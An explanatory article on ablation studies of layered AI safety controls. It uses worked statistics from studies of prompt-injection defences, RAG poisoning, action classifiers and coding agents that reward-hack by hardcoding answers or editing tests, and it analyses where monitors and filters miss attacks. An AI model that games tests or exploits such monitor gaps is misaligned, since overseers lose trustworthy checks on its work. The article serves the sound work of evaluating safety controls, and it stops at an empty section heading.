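# Ablation studies of AI safety controls: measuring what each part of a layered set contributes

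## What does an ablation of safety controls measure?

An ablation study tests what part of a system does by removing that part, running the system again and comparing the result with that of the intact version. In AI safety, the parts studied are controls, which are measures meant to reduce the chance or severity of harm. Developers seldom rely on a single control. They apply several to one AI system, and the full set, in the order the controls act, is called the stack.

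A coding agent, an AI system that reads a company's software, edits files and runs commands, might have six controls. Safety training has taught its model to decline harmful requests. Rules in its instructions forbid certain acts, such as deleting other people's work. An input filter scans the files and web pages the agent reads for instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injections). An action monitor, often a second AI model, judges each command before it runs. Permission limits keep the agent out of machines and accounts that the job does not need. Some commands also require human approval.

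Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes layered controls in its coding agent, Claude Code: a probe that scans incoming text, a classifier that judges actions, a list of harmless actions that skip the classifier, and a fallback to the human user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, reports that its members typically layer controls in this way, and its survey lists gaps in every kind of control. Safety training can fail when someone rewords a request, cheaper classifiers may be less accurate, and human reviewers are slow. But each layer also takes time or money, so developers will eventually ask whether a system needs all of them.

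The word "ablation" comes from biology, where it means the removal of tissue. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, brought it into the field in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Neuroscientists had long used ablation to study nervous systems, from fruit flies' to humans', and *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) later applied their method to two neural networks.

Ablation is now routine in safety work. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) sampled 19 layered defences and found that researchers had measured contributions in 16 of them by removing or isolating components. But *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) points out that researchers across deep learning often run ablations to show that a module they have just added helps. A team that wants to know which components it can safely remove needs more information than such an ablation provides.

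### Risk as a function of the controls that are on

N is the full stack of controls, and S is any subset of it. R(S) is the risk when the controls in S are on and the rest are off. Risk can mean the share of attack attempts that succeed, or the share of sessions that end in a harmful action, as long as the definition is the same in every run. The model, tasks, attackers and scoring must also stay the same, because otherwise a change in R could come from any of them. R(N) is the risk with the full stack, and the team usually compares the other runs with it. R(∅) is the risk with no controls.

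Six controls allow 2⁶ = 64 selections, so for the coding agent R has 64 values. Few real systems let an experimenter measure every value. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI agents in the control room of a safety-critical plant, comes close. A tester can switch ten guardrail layers on and off separately, which gives 1,024 combinations, minus those ruled out by dependencies between the layers. Even with "no controls", one rule-based classifier stays on in every run because it is part of the environment. The benchmark also has a safety adviser with four grades of authority, from absent to a veto that nobody can override, so a control can have more than two settings. "Off" can also mean more than one thing, because a disabled control's inputs still have to go somewhere.

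The marginal contribution of control i to a selection S that lacks it is the fall in risk when i joins:

Δ(i, S) = R(S) − R(S ∪ {i})

It is positive when the control helps and negative when the control makes matters worse. Two special cases are the easiest to run. Leave-one-out starts from the full stack and removes one control:

LOO(i) = R(N ∖ {i}) − R(N)

Add-one-in starts from a system without controls and adds one:

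AOI(i) = R(∅) − R({i})

Leave-one-out measures the marginal contribution of control i when every other control is present, Δ(i, N ∖ {i}), and add-one-in measures it when no other control is present, Δ(i, ∅). For six controls, each method takes only seven runs. But the other five controls can be combined in 30 other ways, and i may contribute a different amount to each combination.

### Two controls that cover for each other

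Suppose the coding agent had just two controls, A and B, and a test gave these risks:

| Controls on | Risk |
|---|---|
| none | 20% |
| A | 4% |
| B | 4% |
| A and B | 4% |

Leave-one-out gives A a score of R({B}) − R({A, B}) = 4 − 4 = 0 points, and B also scores zero. Add-one-in gives each of them 20 − 4 = 16 points. The zeros are accurate, because on this test A adds nothing when B is running, and B adds nothing when A is running. But it would be a mistake to drop both controls because each scored zero, since risk would climb back to 20%. The add-one-in scores overstate the combined effect, since they sum to 32 points and the pair together removes only 16.

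The credit each control gets depends on the order in which the team installs them. If A goes in first, it adds 16 points and B adds none; if B goes in first, the figures swap. (The Shapley value, one way of dividing the credit, averages over the possible orders.) The reverse pattern occurs when two controls work only together. Suppose a monitor only raises flags, and a reviewer looks only at flagged commands. Neither stops anything alone, so add-one-in gives both zero, but removing either from the working pair loses all the protection. Statisticians call both patterns interactions. In both cases, a control's contribution is defined only when the other active controls are specified.

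Real controls overlap in the same way, if less neatly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw one approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and Anthropic also ran its action classifier on the same commands. The testers blocked 143 and the classifier 937. The classifier caught 800 that testers had approved, while the testers caught 6 that the classifier let through. On the assumption that a block from either one stops the command, those counts yield R for all four selections:

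| Controls on | Dangerous commands let through | Share of 1,053 |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1,053 | 100% |
| human approval | 910 | 86.4% |
| action classifier | 116 | 11.0% |
| both | 110 | 10.4% |

Human approval adds 13.6 points by itself and about 0.6 points when added to the classifier. Both figures are correct, and a company could publish either. Overlap reduces the classifier's contribution proportionally less, from 89.0 points by itself to 76.0 when added to human approval.

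The last row of the table is a calculation, however, because nobody tested the two controls together. People who know that a classifier has already vetted a command might check it less carefully. They might also check more carefully if the classifier spared them most of the prompts, since the testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were also working on a test project and had nothing of their own at stake. The company that ran the study was using it to justify a change to its product.

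*Masked Erosion* (2026) shows what the two-control example can lead to when changes are repeated. It studies agents that improve themselves in a loop, with a gate that accepts or rejects each new version. In five of the six loops it calls greedy, the agent ended unprotected. None did under a stricter gate, which accepted a new version only if it stayed protected after the removal of any one layer. Six loops are few, and the reported p-value of .031 is what a one-sided sign test gives when five pairs differ, all in the same direction. Still, the stricter gate's logic is worth keeping. It requires every leave-one-out score to be close to zero because a zero means the other layers still protect the agent without the removed one, whereas someone trying to cut costs would take the same zero as a sign that the layer is wasteful.

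Safety training is also part of the stack, so changing the model can change what every other control contributes. *SafeRedirect* (2026) removed components of a defensive prompt one at a time on several models. On Grok, removing component P2 raised the rate of unsafe output from 4.0% to 81.7%, while removing P3 made little difference (3.0%). On Kimi, removing P2 made little difference (3.0% to 2.7%), while removing P3 raised the rate to 23.3%. A team that tested only on Grok would have removed P3, which was needed on Kimi. The models differ in more than their safety training, so the experiment can't show why the results differ.

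A control can also look useless because the model resists nearly all the attacks without it. In tests for Anthropic, the firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on several models. None of the 720 attempts on each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode. With the extra safeguards off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, which would be two successes if the average covers the same three models. A difference of two in 2,160 attempts cannot show either that auto mode helps on this test or that it is weak. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without its automatic reviewer and 5.83% with it, a contribution of 13.2 percentage points. This larger contribution does not show that OpenAI's reviewer is the better control, because it had far more attacks left to stop.

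### Several harms, several costs

So far R has been one number, but it needs a separate value for each harm h, written R_h(S), because controls address different harms. Anthropic lists four reasons why a coding agent might do something dangerous: it goes further than the user wanted, it makes an honest mistake about what a command will affect, a prompt injection hijacks it, or it pursues a goal of its own. Permission limits can help in all four cases. The input filter addresses only prompt injection, so on a test made up of honest mistakes, its leave-one-out score will be zero however good the filter is.

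An ablation also needs to measure each component's drawbacks, mainly false refusals, delay and lost usefulness, because some components exist only to reduce them. In Anthropic's two-stage action classifier, a fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower stage reconsiders the flagged ones and releases some. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which the agent had overreached. With the slower stage added, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of the overreaching ones. The slower stage's marginal contribution to safety is therefore negative, by roughly ten percentage points. The set of real cases held only 52 actions, so the gap is about five cases, but the miss rate also rose on a synthetic set of 1,000 attempts to leak data, from 1.8% to 5.7%. An ablation that measured only risk would have favored removing the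 slower stage, but Anthropic kept it because a monitor that blocks one harmless action in twelve would be hard to tolerate.

Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, designed a tidy way to lay all this out, which they call a marginal contribution matrix. Each row is a control and each column a safety outcome. The cell where they meet holds the leave-one-out score of that control on that outcome:

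M(i, h) = R_h(N ∖ {i}) − R_h(N)

A team can also add columns to the matrix for delay or false refusals. The system in the paper was an AI assistant inside a business application for client records, with three removable controls. Permission filtering hides actions that the user may not take, validation rejects incomplete or malformed requests, and confirmation holds multi-step jobs until a person approves them. The plan was to switch off one control at a time, but the paper describes the tests in two ways. In one passage, each removal is to be tested on all five families of safety-critical tasks, and in another, only on the tasks that the missing control targets. The narrower plan would leave most of the matrix blank, including the cells that could show whether a control helps against a harm it was not built for.

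Sohail and Haider switched off all three controls at once, a block ablation, and left removing them one at a time to future work. With the controls on, the assistant completed 23 of 25 tasks and did nothing unsafe. With them off, it completed 17 and twice changed the wrong client's records. The controls therefore made the assistant more useful on these tasks, in part because the model could see from the validation results which fields were missing. They also slowed it down, from about 4.5 to 6 seconds per action.

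The safety result is much weaker evidence than it may look. If two unsafe outcomes fell at random among the 50 trials, both would occur in the unprotected trials about one time in four. And because all three controls were turned off together, we can't tell which of them would have prevented the two errors. The paper marks as "confirmed" its hypothesis that disabling an individual layer raises the harm that layer targets without affecting the rest, but confirming this would require removing the layers one at a time. One of its findings also suggests that a cell of the matrix would be zero. With the permission filter off, three unauthorised actions reached the application's own backend checks, which stayed on throughout and stopped all three.

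In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) removed controls module by module from a set of five that guard an agent working unattended through many rounds of tasks. They had to consider overlap between the modules while building the system. Their intake module gives each new piece of work a suspicion score but does not reject work on the score alone, partly because attackers can defeat such a score through wording. They also needed some attacks to get past intake so that the ablations could isolate the modules behind it.

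### From a measured rate to risk in the world

An attack success rate is conditional on an attack. It gives the chance that an attempt succeeds and leaves out how often anyone tries and how bad the result would be. The expected harm over a year brings these together:

H(S) = Σ_h n_h × R_h(S) × c_h

Here n_h is the number of occasions in the year on which harm h could occur, R_h(S) is the measured rate at which the stack fails on them, and c_h is the average damage when it does. Suppose dropping one control raises the success rate of a rare attack from 1% to 3%, and dropping another raises the rate of a common mishap from 10% to 11%. If there are ten attacks and 10,000 occasions for the mishap in a year, the first change adds 0.2 incidents and the second adds 100. Which change is worse also depends on c_h for each harm, which an ablation does not measure.

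The measured rates do not transfer directly to ordinary use. After Anthropic strengthened its classifier against synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a British safety company, the miss rate on the attack sets fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against taking 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were designed to find the classifier's weak points. Anthropic also graded the severity of harm in real sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Serious harm (7 or above) that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. A safety system had already flagged all of these sessions, so the percentages do not describe sessions in general. Users were also not randomly assigned to a mode, so part of the gap may come from who uses each mode and for what.

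The number of attempts is harder to estimate than the success rate. The Frontier Model Forum describes early efforts that ask experts how many potential attackers there are, what resources they have and how long they would keep trying. The number may also depend on S, since attackers who learn that a filter has been removed have more reason to try. Persistence matters because the chance of at least one failure grows with each round of work. If failures are independent and a stack fails with probability ε on each round, that chance is 1 − (1 − ε)^k after k rounds. Wu and colleagues calculate that a defence that is 95% effective on a single task will more likely than not have failed at least once by the fourteenth round.

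## How is credit divided when controls overlap?

When controls overlap, leave-one-out and add-one-in ablations give different estimates of a control's contribution, and neither tests the combinations in between. A full factorial design tests every combination of the controls being on and off, which takes 2^k conditions for k controls. With two or three controls this is practical, and a team can calculate every marginal contribution directly from the results. With large stacks, a team usually has to test a chosen fraction of the combinations.

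### A two-by-two experiment on reward hacking

The smallest full factorial has two controls and four conditions. Gomez (2026) ran one on coding agents in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* Reward hacking means passing a test without doing the work the test is supposed to measure. A coding agent does this when it writes the expected answers into its program (hardcoding) or edits the test files until they pass.

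Agents do it most when the test is broken, so Gomez chose nine programming problems with faulty checkers. Several of the problems allow any valid answer, but their checkers accept only one, so an agent can solve the problem and still fail.

One control was an escalation channel, a tool that let the agent report a problem to a human reviewer. The other was an anti-reward-hacking policy, a document in the agent's workspace that forbade editing tests and hardcoding answers. Eight models tried each problem five times in each condition, for 360 runs per condition. A run counted as reward hacking if an AI judge found hardcoded answers in the final code or if a test file had changed.

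| Controls on | Runs with reward hacking (of 360) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 85 | 23.6% |
| channel | 54 | 15.0% |
| policy | 35 | 9.7% |
| both | 19 | 5.3% |

These four rates yield every marginal contribution, in percentage points:

| | Channel | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Add-one-in | 23.6 − 15.0 = 8.6 | 23.6 − 9.7 = 13.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 9.7 − 5.3 = 4.4 | 15.0 − 5.3 = 9.7 |
| Average of the two | 6.5 | 11.8 |

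Statisticians call the last row the main effects. A control's main effect is its marginal contribution averaged over every setting of the other controls. With n controls, the formula is:

ME(i) = (1 / 2^(n−1)) × Σ Δ(i, S), summed over every selection S that lacks i

Pooling the runs gives the same answer. Reward hacking occurred in 73 of 720 runs with the channel on (10.1%) and 120 of 720 with it off (16.7%). All 1,440 runs help to estimate both the channel's effect and the policy's, so two separate experiments would have needed more runs for the same precision.

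The interaction is what remains after adding up the separate effects:

I(i, j) = [R(∅) − R({i, j})] − [AOI(i) + AOI(j)]

For Gomez's data, the interaction is 18.3 − 22.5 = −4.2 points. A negative interaction means the controls overlap, and a positive one means they achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction is also the change in either control's contribution when the other is switched on. The channel's contribution falls from 8.6 to 4.4 points, and the policy's falls from 13.9 to 9.7.

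Interactions are harder to measure than main effects because, with equal numbers of runs in each condition, their standard error is twice as large. Even if all of Gomez's runs were independent, the interaction's standard error would be about 3.5 points, so the overlap of 4.2 points could easily be due to chance. The runs are not independent, because they come from only nine problems, on which the rate of reward hacking without controls ranged from 2.5% to 77.5%. Gomez estimates that for comparisons across problems, the 360 runs in a condition are worth about 27 independent ones. Even with this added uncertainty, the fall from 23.6% to 5.3% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the overlap could be.

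### Interaction depends on the scale

The overlap also disappears when the results are expressed as odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. In Gomez's main statistical model, which allows for differences between AI models and problems, the channel divided the odds of reward hacking by 2.14 and the policy by 4.10. If the two controls did not interact on this scale, together they would divide the odds by 2.14 × 4.10 = 8.8. The estimate for both is 9.2 (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 16.8), so their effects nearly multiply and, if anything, the controls do slightly better together than expected.

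Simple ratios explain why the two scales give different results. The channel prevented 36% of the reward hacking when used alone, and 46% of what remained when added to the policy. Because the policy had already prevented more than half of the cases, that 46% amounted to fewer percentage points.

When two controls are both strong, their effects measured in percentage points almost always overlap, because risk cannot fall below zero. For example, two controls that each remove 60% of the risk can't together remove 120%. Percentage points are therefore a poor scale for judging whether two controls interfere with each other, and ratios or odds are usually better. But percentage points are the right scale for counting incidents. Over 10,000 runs like these, removing the channel while keeping the policy on adds about 440 cases.

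### Eight models behind one average

The pooled rates also combine models that responded in quite different ways. These are the runs with reward hacking, out of 45 per cell, for four of the eight:

| Model | Neither | Channel | Policy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 17 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11 | 13 | 14 | 8 |

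For Fable, either control was enough on its own, so both score zero under leave-one-out, like the redundant pair in the invented example. For Luna, the policy accounted for all of the improvement. Gemini 3.5 Flash got worse under either control alone and improved only under both. Its add-one-in scores are −2 runs for the channel and −3 for the policy, while its leave-one-out scores are +6 and +5. Gemini's interaction is +8 runs and Grok's is −8, so the two cancel in the pooled figures.

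Gemini's reversal rests on differences of only two or three runs. These differences were 4 and 7 points, and with 45 runs per cell, Gomez could reliably detect only differences of roughly 14 to 22 points. A fifth condition gives better evidence that a control can backfire on this model. When the only control was a short prompt instruction to avoid reward hacking, Gemini 3.5 Flash hacked in 22 of 45 runs, twice as many as with no control.

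A factorial design assumes that each control stays the same in every condition, but Gomez reworded the instructions for the combined condition. Agents with only the policy read that they should not complete a task that conflicted with it, while agents with both controls read that they must escalate. This change in wording may explain some of the extra effect the controls appeared to have together. The channel's own instructions also included the advice that reporting "is always preferable to gaming the tests". That advice is itself a small policy, so it could have created some of the overlap.

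The scores also depend on which runs are counted. In 70 of the 95 runs with edited test files, the agent's solution was correct anyway. Leaving those runs out lowers the four rates to 15.3%, 10.6%, 4.7% and 3.6%, and the channel's leave-one-out score falls from 4.4 points to 1.1. However, none of these scores reflects the value of the channel's reports. In 73 of the 720 runs where the channel was available, a report identified a defect that monitoring of the agent's reasoning had missed, so a team that wanted those reports would keep the channel even at 1.1 points.

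### The Shapley value

Together, the two controls reduced reward hacking by 18.3 points. The add-one-in scores total 22.5 and the leave-one-out scores total 14.1, so neither set adds up to the combined reduction. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group of players gains by cooperating, and the rule also works for dividing credit among controls.

Imagine installing the controls one at a time and crediting each with the fall in risk when it goes in. If the channel goes in first, it earns 8.6 points and the policy earns the remaining 9.7. If the policy goes in first, it earns 13.9 and the channel earns 4.4. The Shapley value is a control's average credit over all possible orders:

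- channel: (8.6 + 4.4) / 2 = 6.5 points
- policy: (13.9 + 9.7) / 2 = 11.8 points

The two values sum to 18.3. In general, with n controls:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × Δ(i, S), summed over every selection S that lacks i

|S| is the number of controls in S, and the fraction in brackets is the share of orders in which exactly those controls go in before i. With three controls, the weight is a third when i goes in first, a third when it goes in last, and a sixth for each of the two cases where it goes in second. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every size of S, rather than to every combination of controls as the main effect does. With two controls the two measures are equal, which is why 6.5 and 11.8 have already appeared as main effects.

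The rule is appealing because it is the only one that meets four conditions. The controls' values sum to the total fall in risk. Controls that contribute equally to every combination get equal values. A control that never changes the risk gets a value of zero. If the risk is the sum of two harms, a control's value is the sum of its values for each harm.

Under the equal-credit condition, the formula for two controls gives each one its add-one-in score plus half of the interaction. Here each control loses 2.1 of the 4.2 points of overlap. This equal split is a convention about fairness, and no experiment could show that half the overlap belongs to the channel.

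### Three layers, eight combinations

Two factorial studies of retrieval systems show how much a single score can omit. A retrieval system looks up documents and gives them to a language model, which bases its answer on them. Anyone who can poison the collection by adding false documents may be able to change the answers.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, tested three controls on an assistant for UK building regulations. The retrieval layer lowers the ranking of documents that are missing from an official register. The graph layer compares numbers in the system's map of facts with a table of trusted values. The generation layer checks each sentence of the answer against the source it cites. If it cannot confirm a sentence, it replaces the answer with advice to consult the original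 text.

The main measure was accuracy on 72 questions that the attack had targeted, each asked three times. Refusals by the system counted as wrong answers.

| Layers on | Correct | Attack success | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 42.1% | 15.7% | 0% |
| retrieval | 85.6% | 2.3% | 0% |
| graph | 44.9% | 16.7% | 0% |
| generation | 4.6% | 4.6% | 72.2% |
| retrieval + graph | 84.3% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
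| retrieval + generation | 19.4% | 0% | 76.9% |
| graph + generation | 6.9% | 4.6% | 68.5% |
| all three | 16.7% | 0% | 79.6% |

The retrieval layer adds 43.5 points of accuracy alone but only 14.8 with the generation layer, an interaction of −28.7 points. The generation layer refuses about three-quarters of the questions, including many that the retrieval layer has made it possible to answer correctly. The choice of scale also matters here, because the retrieval layer doubles the number of correct answers when used alone, from 91 to 185 of 216, but quadruples them when used with the generation layer, from 10 to 42. Measured by ratios, the retrieval layer looks more useful when combined with a control that cancels most of its benefit, so points are the more sensible choice here.

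The graph layer's four contributions range from −2.8 to +2.8 points. The undefended system's accuracy varied more than that across three repeats, from 38.9% to 47.2%, so the changes of sign are not meaningful.

Applying the Shapley formula to He's table produces two very different verdicts on the same experiment:

| Layer | Credit for accuracy | Credit for lower attack success |
|---|---|---|
| retrieval | +26.8 points | +9.3 points |
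| graph | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| generation | −52.4 | +6.7 |

The generation layer gets more than two-fifths of the credit for removing 15.7 points of attack success, but it also lowered accuracy by 58 to 74 points on questions that nobody had attacked. An attack fails when the assistant refuses to answer, so a control can get credit for security by stopping the system from working. The retrieval layer did well because the planted documents were not on the register, and it would do nothing against a false document that was. The study tested only one system, running one language model.

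Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) concluded in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* that the combined effect of their layers exceeds the sum of the layers' individual contributions. Their customer-support chatbot had an input layer that screens the user's message, a context layer that labels text by how far the model should trust it, and an output layer that checks the reply. They based the conclusion on results averaged over three language models, and it can be checked against their results for all eight combinations of layers. The last column below shows what the attack success rate would be if each layer always let through the same fraction of attacks as it did alone.

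| Layers on | Attack success | Prediction if the effects multiply |
|---|---|---|
| none | 71.4% | |
| input | 44.2% | |
| context | 51.8% | |
| output | 38.6% | |
| input + context | 31.5% | 32.1% |
| input + output | 26.7% | 23.9% |
| context + output | 22.4% | 28.0% |
| all three | 11.3% | 17.3% |

The claim that the layers do more together than their separate effects predict is false in percentage points. Alone, the layers cut attack success by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 points, which sums to 79.6, while the full stack cut it by 60.1. The stack could not have matched that sum, because attack success was only 71.4% without any layers. The claim holds on the multiplicative scale. If each layer cut attack success by the same proportion as it did alone, 17.3% of attacks would get through the full stack, but only 11.3% did. On this scale, the input and output layers together did worse than predicted,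 while the context and output layers together did better.

An odd result for harmless messages makes the other results harder to trust. The full stack blocked or altered 4.8% of these messages, while the input layer alone blocked or altered 5.1%. Because the input layer acts first, the full stack should also stop any harmless message that the input layer stops, so adding layers should not lower the figure. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the context layer catches attacks before they reach the output layer, but this can't explain the lower figure because harmless messages contain no attacks. The layers may have run with different settings in different conditions, or the results may contain an error.

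### Components that hurt

A factorial study of five components found negative contributions, although it measured capability, not safety. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to language models to make them better agents: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. In the main test, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered 100 questions that each required several facts. Each answer received a score from 0 to 1 for overlap with the correct wording.

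Tool use alone scored 0.284, and all five components together scored 0.210. The Shapley values were:

| Component | Shapley value |
|---|---|
| tool use | +0.177 |
| structured reasoning | +0.028 |
| reflection | +0.004 |
| memory | −0.016 |
| planning | −0.029 |

Planning lowered the score in 15 of the 16 combinations it could join, so its negative value is a fair summary of its effect. The average of +0.028 for structured reasoning is less informative, because the effect changed direction depending on which components were already present. Adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, but adding it to planning, tool use and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254.

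That reversal is weak evidence, however, because most of the 32 scores come from a single run. Liu repeated some combinations ten times, and the one that scored 0.254 averaged 0.170 over the ten runs, which would erase most of the gain. Tool use alone also dropped, to 0.233. The evidence that components can do harm is stronger. Over the ten runs, adding reflection to tool use lowered the average to 0.193 (p = .008), and adding all four other components lowered it to 0.177 (p = .023). On a larger Llama model, adding reflection to tool use instead raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441, but only in a single run.

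Liu also found that a model with main effects and no interactions explains 91.6% of the variation between the 32 scores, and concluded that developers can judge each component independently. That conclusion doesn't follow, because whether tool use was on explains about 86% of the variation by itself. The remaining components could interact in many ways without changing the fit much, and a team deciding which of them to drop would still need to know about those interactions.

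### Diminishing returns and submodularity

It is natural to expect that each new control will add less than it would have added to a smaller stack, because there is less risk left to remove. The mathematical name for this is submodularity. The fall in risk is submodular if, for every control i and every pair of selections S and T where T contains everything in S and neither contains i:

Δ(i, S) ≥ Δ(i, T)

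When returns diminish, a control's add-one-in result is the most it can contribute to any combination, and its leave-one-out result is the least. If, in addition, no control ever does harm, a team that builds its stack greedily, adding whichever control helps most at each step, is certain to achieve at least 63% of the largest reduction possible with the same number of controls.

Gomez's pooled results fit the diminishing-returns condition, but those for Gemini 3.5 Flash do not, because each control helped only when the other was present. He's accuracy figures satisfy the condition in every comparison. That did not make the full stack a good one, because a control can meet the condition and still lower accuracy. In the chatbot study, the output layer contributed 17.5 points alongside the input layer and 20.2 points alongside the input and context layers, which violates the condition. However,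 the 2.7-point gap may be noise, since there were only 284 test attacks.

Five components allow 325 comparisons of this kind, and in Liu's study 183 of them, or 56%, broke the rule. If each component always contributed the same amount, random noise alone would break the rule in about half of the comparisons, which is within the confidence interval for Liu's figure (43% to 66%). None of the 20 largest violations was individually significant after Liu corrected for the number of tests. Liu puts more weight on a ratio that compares gains in smaller and larger combinations. Its median was 0.52, while submodularity requires at least 1. The ratio is hard to interpret, though, because so many of the gains are negative or close to zero.

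Liu's example of greedy selection failing is also flawed. Liu reports that, on a set of math questions, the greedy method stopped at tool use alone, with 22% of answers correct, and missed the best combination, which reached 43%. But the paper's results give 33% for tool use with reflection, so the method would have added reflection. Adding structured reasoning next would have brought it to 43%. The study therefore doesn't show whether agent components break the rule often enough to mislead a team that adds them greedily. A pair like the flagging monitor and its reviewer would certainly mislead such a team, because neither stops anything alone.

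### What a Shapley value cannot say

A team with a working stack usually wants to know what would happen if it removed a control now. The Shapley value does not measure this, because it averages the control's effect over many stacks that the team would never deploy. For the coding agent with six controls, only a sixth of the weight falls on removing a control from the full stack. Another sixth falls on adding it to an agent with no safety training, permission limits or other protection.

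The chatbot study shows that the difference can change a decision. These figures follow from the results for its eight combinations, in percentage points of attack success:

| Layer | Add-one-in | Shapley value | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| input | 27.2 | 18.1 | 11.1 |
| context | 19.6 | 16.5 | 15.4 |
| output | 32.8 | 25.5 | 20.2 |

A team using Shapley values to choose which layer to drop would drop the context layer, which would raise attack success by 15.4 points. Dropping the input layer instead would raise it by only 11.1 points. The input layer has the higher Shapley value because it contributes so much in small stacks, but that doesn't help a team running the full stack.

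Shapley values also depend on which controls are listed. If a team adds an exact copy of a filter to the list, the two copies must receive equal credit, and their combined share can differ from the original filter's share even though the risk with the full stack is unchanged. This makes Shapley values a weak basis for deciding which controls to fund.

A team also cannot add up Shapley values to find how much removing several controls would raise attack success. For the chatbot's input and context layers, the values sum to 34.6 percentage points, but removing both layers raises attack success by 27.3 points, from 11.3% to 38.6%. The team can only measure that increase by testing the chatbot with both layers removed.

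## How are many controls tested in blocks?

A stack of 24 controls has 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 on-off combinations, and testing them all at one minute each would take almost 32 years. Changing one control at a time takes far fewer runs, where a run tests one combination on the whole test set. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (Woods and Lewis, 2015) describes a design that needs 2k + 2 runs for k controls. For 24 controls that is 50 runs: the full stack, the system with no controls, 24 leave-one-out runs and 24 add-one-in runs. A large gap between a control's leave-one-out and add-one-in scores suggests that it interacts with other controls. But 24 controls form 276 pairs, and the gap doesn't show which pairs interact.

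Block ablation is a compromise between these designs. The team sorts its controls into groups, switches each group on or off as if it were a single control, and then tests the individual controls in the groups that affect the results.

### A two-stage plan for 24 controls

Suppose a coding agent's 24 controls fall into six blocks of four: instructions, input filters, permission limits, action monitors, output checks and approval rules. In the first stage, the team tests combinations of blocks and finds that the input filters and the action monitors matter most. In the second stage, it tests the individual controls in those two blocks, one block at a time, and leaves the other blocks on.

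| Stage | What the team varies | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | six blocks, each entirely on or off | 2⁶ = 64 |
| 2 | the four input filters, with the other 20 controls on | 2⁴ = 16 |
| 2 | the four action monitors, with the other 20 controls on | 2⁴ = 16 |

The plan takes 96 runs. Testing only a carefully chosen half of the first-stage combinations, called a half fraction, cuts that stage to 32 runs and the total to 64.

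The plan can still miss controls that matter. Suppose one input filter and one action monitor stop the same attacks. In the second stage, each scores zero because the other is always on. To find the overlap, the team would have to open both blocks together, which takes 2⁸ = 256 runs, or 64 in a suitable fraction. The plan also doesn't measure individual controls in the four blocks that stay closed. One of those blocks might contain a control that lowers risk and another that raises it by the same amount.

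If the half fraction consists of the runs with an even number of blocks on, it includes the full stack but no run with exactly one block off, so the team would have to infer every leave-one-out score from other runs. Adding the six missing runs brings the first stage to 38 runs, still well below the 64 in the full design.

### Three blocks of safeguards in eight runs

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) reports a full factorial test of three blocks of safeguards for systems in which several AI agents work together. The local block contains three checks inside each agent, which look for planted instructions in user messages, planted instructions in tool results, and actions the user did not intend. The deterministic block is ordinary code that checks which agents may contact each other, in what format and with what capabilities. The semantic block judges whether a message's topic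 suits the agent's role.

The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Terra and were tested on six benchmarks. Two of them appear below beside the overall rate. In ACIArena, malicious instructions spread from agent to agent. In OverThink, decoy text makes an agent waste effort on reasoning.

| Blocks on | Attack success, overall | ACIArena | OverThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 27.1% | 24.0% | 34.5% |
| local | 7.8% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
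| deterministic | 26.4% | 22.3% | 33.4% |
| semantic | 21.7% | 12.0% | 34.6% |
| local + deterministic | 7.7% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| local + semantic | 5.1% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| deterministic + semantic | 22.0% | 11.1% | 34.8% |
| all three | 4.8% | 11.0% | 0.0% |

Removing the local block from the full stack raises overall attack success by 17.2 points, while removing the semantic block raises it by 2.9. The ranking reverses on ACIArena, where removing the local block adds 0.1 points and removing the semantic block adds 11.2. The local block has the larger overall effect partly because OverThink supplies 2,324 of the 6,615 attack cases. OverThink accounts for about 12 of the 19 points that the local block removes when used alone. A team worried about instructions spreading between agents should test the individual controls in the semantic block first, even though the local block has the larger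 overall effect.

The deterministic block's contribution to the overall rate ranges from −0.3 to +0.7 points, which is within the margin of error. That could mean the checks are weak, or that few of these attacks break a rule about routes or formats. The experiment also has no second stage for the local block. Its three checks are always on or off together, so the results can't show whether one of them accounts for the block's entire effect.

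Other studies remove blocks of several sizes. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) reports tests of an AI assistant for electricity-grid control rooms. The tests switch off some protections one at a time, two number-handling stages both separately and together, and the whole governance layer at once. Testing the two stages both ways shows how they interact. The result of removing the whole layer is harder to interpret, because the model then also receives raw tool outputs and a different prompt.

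### Choosing the blocks

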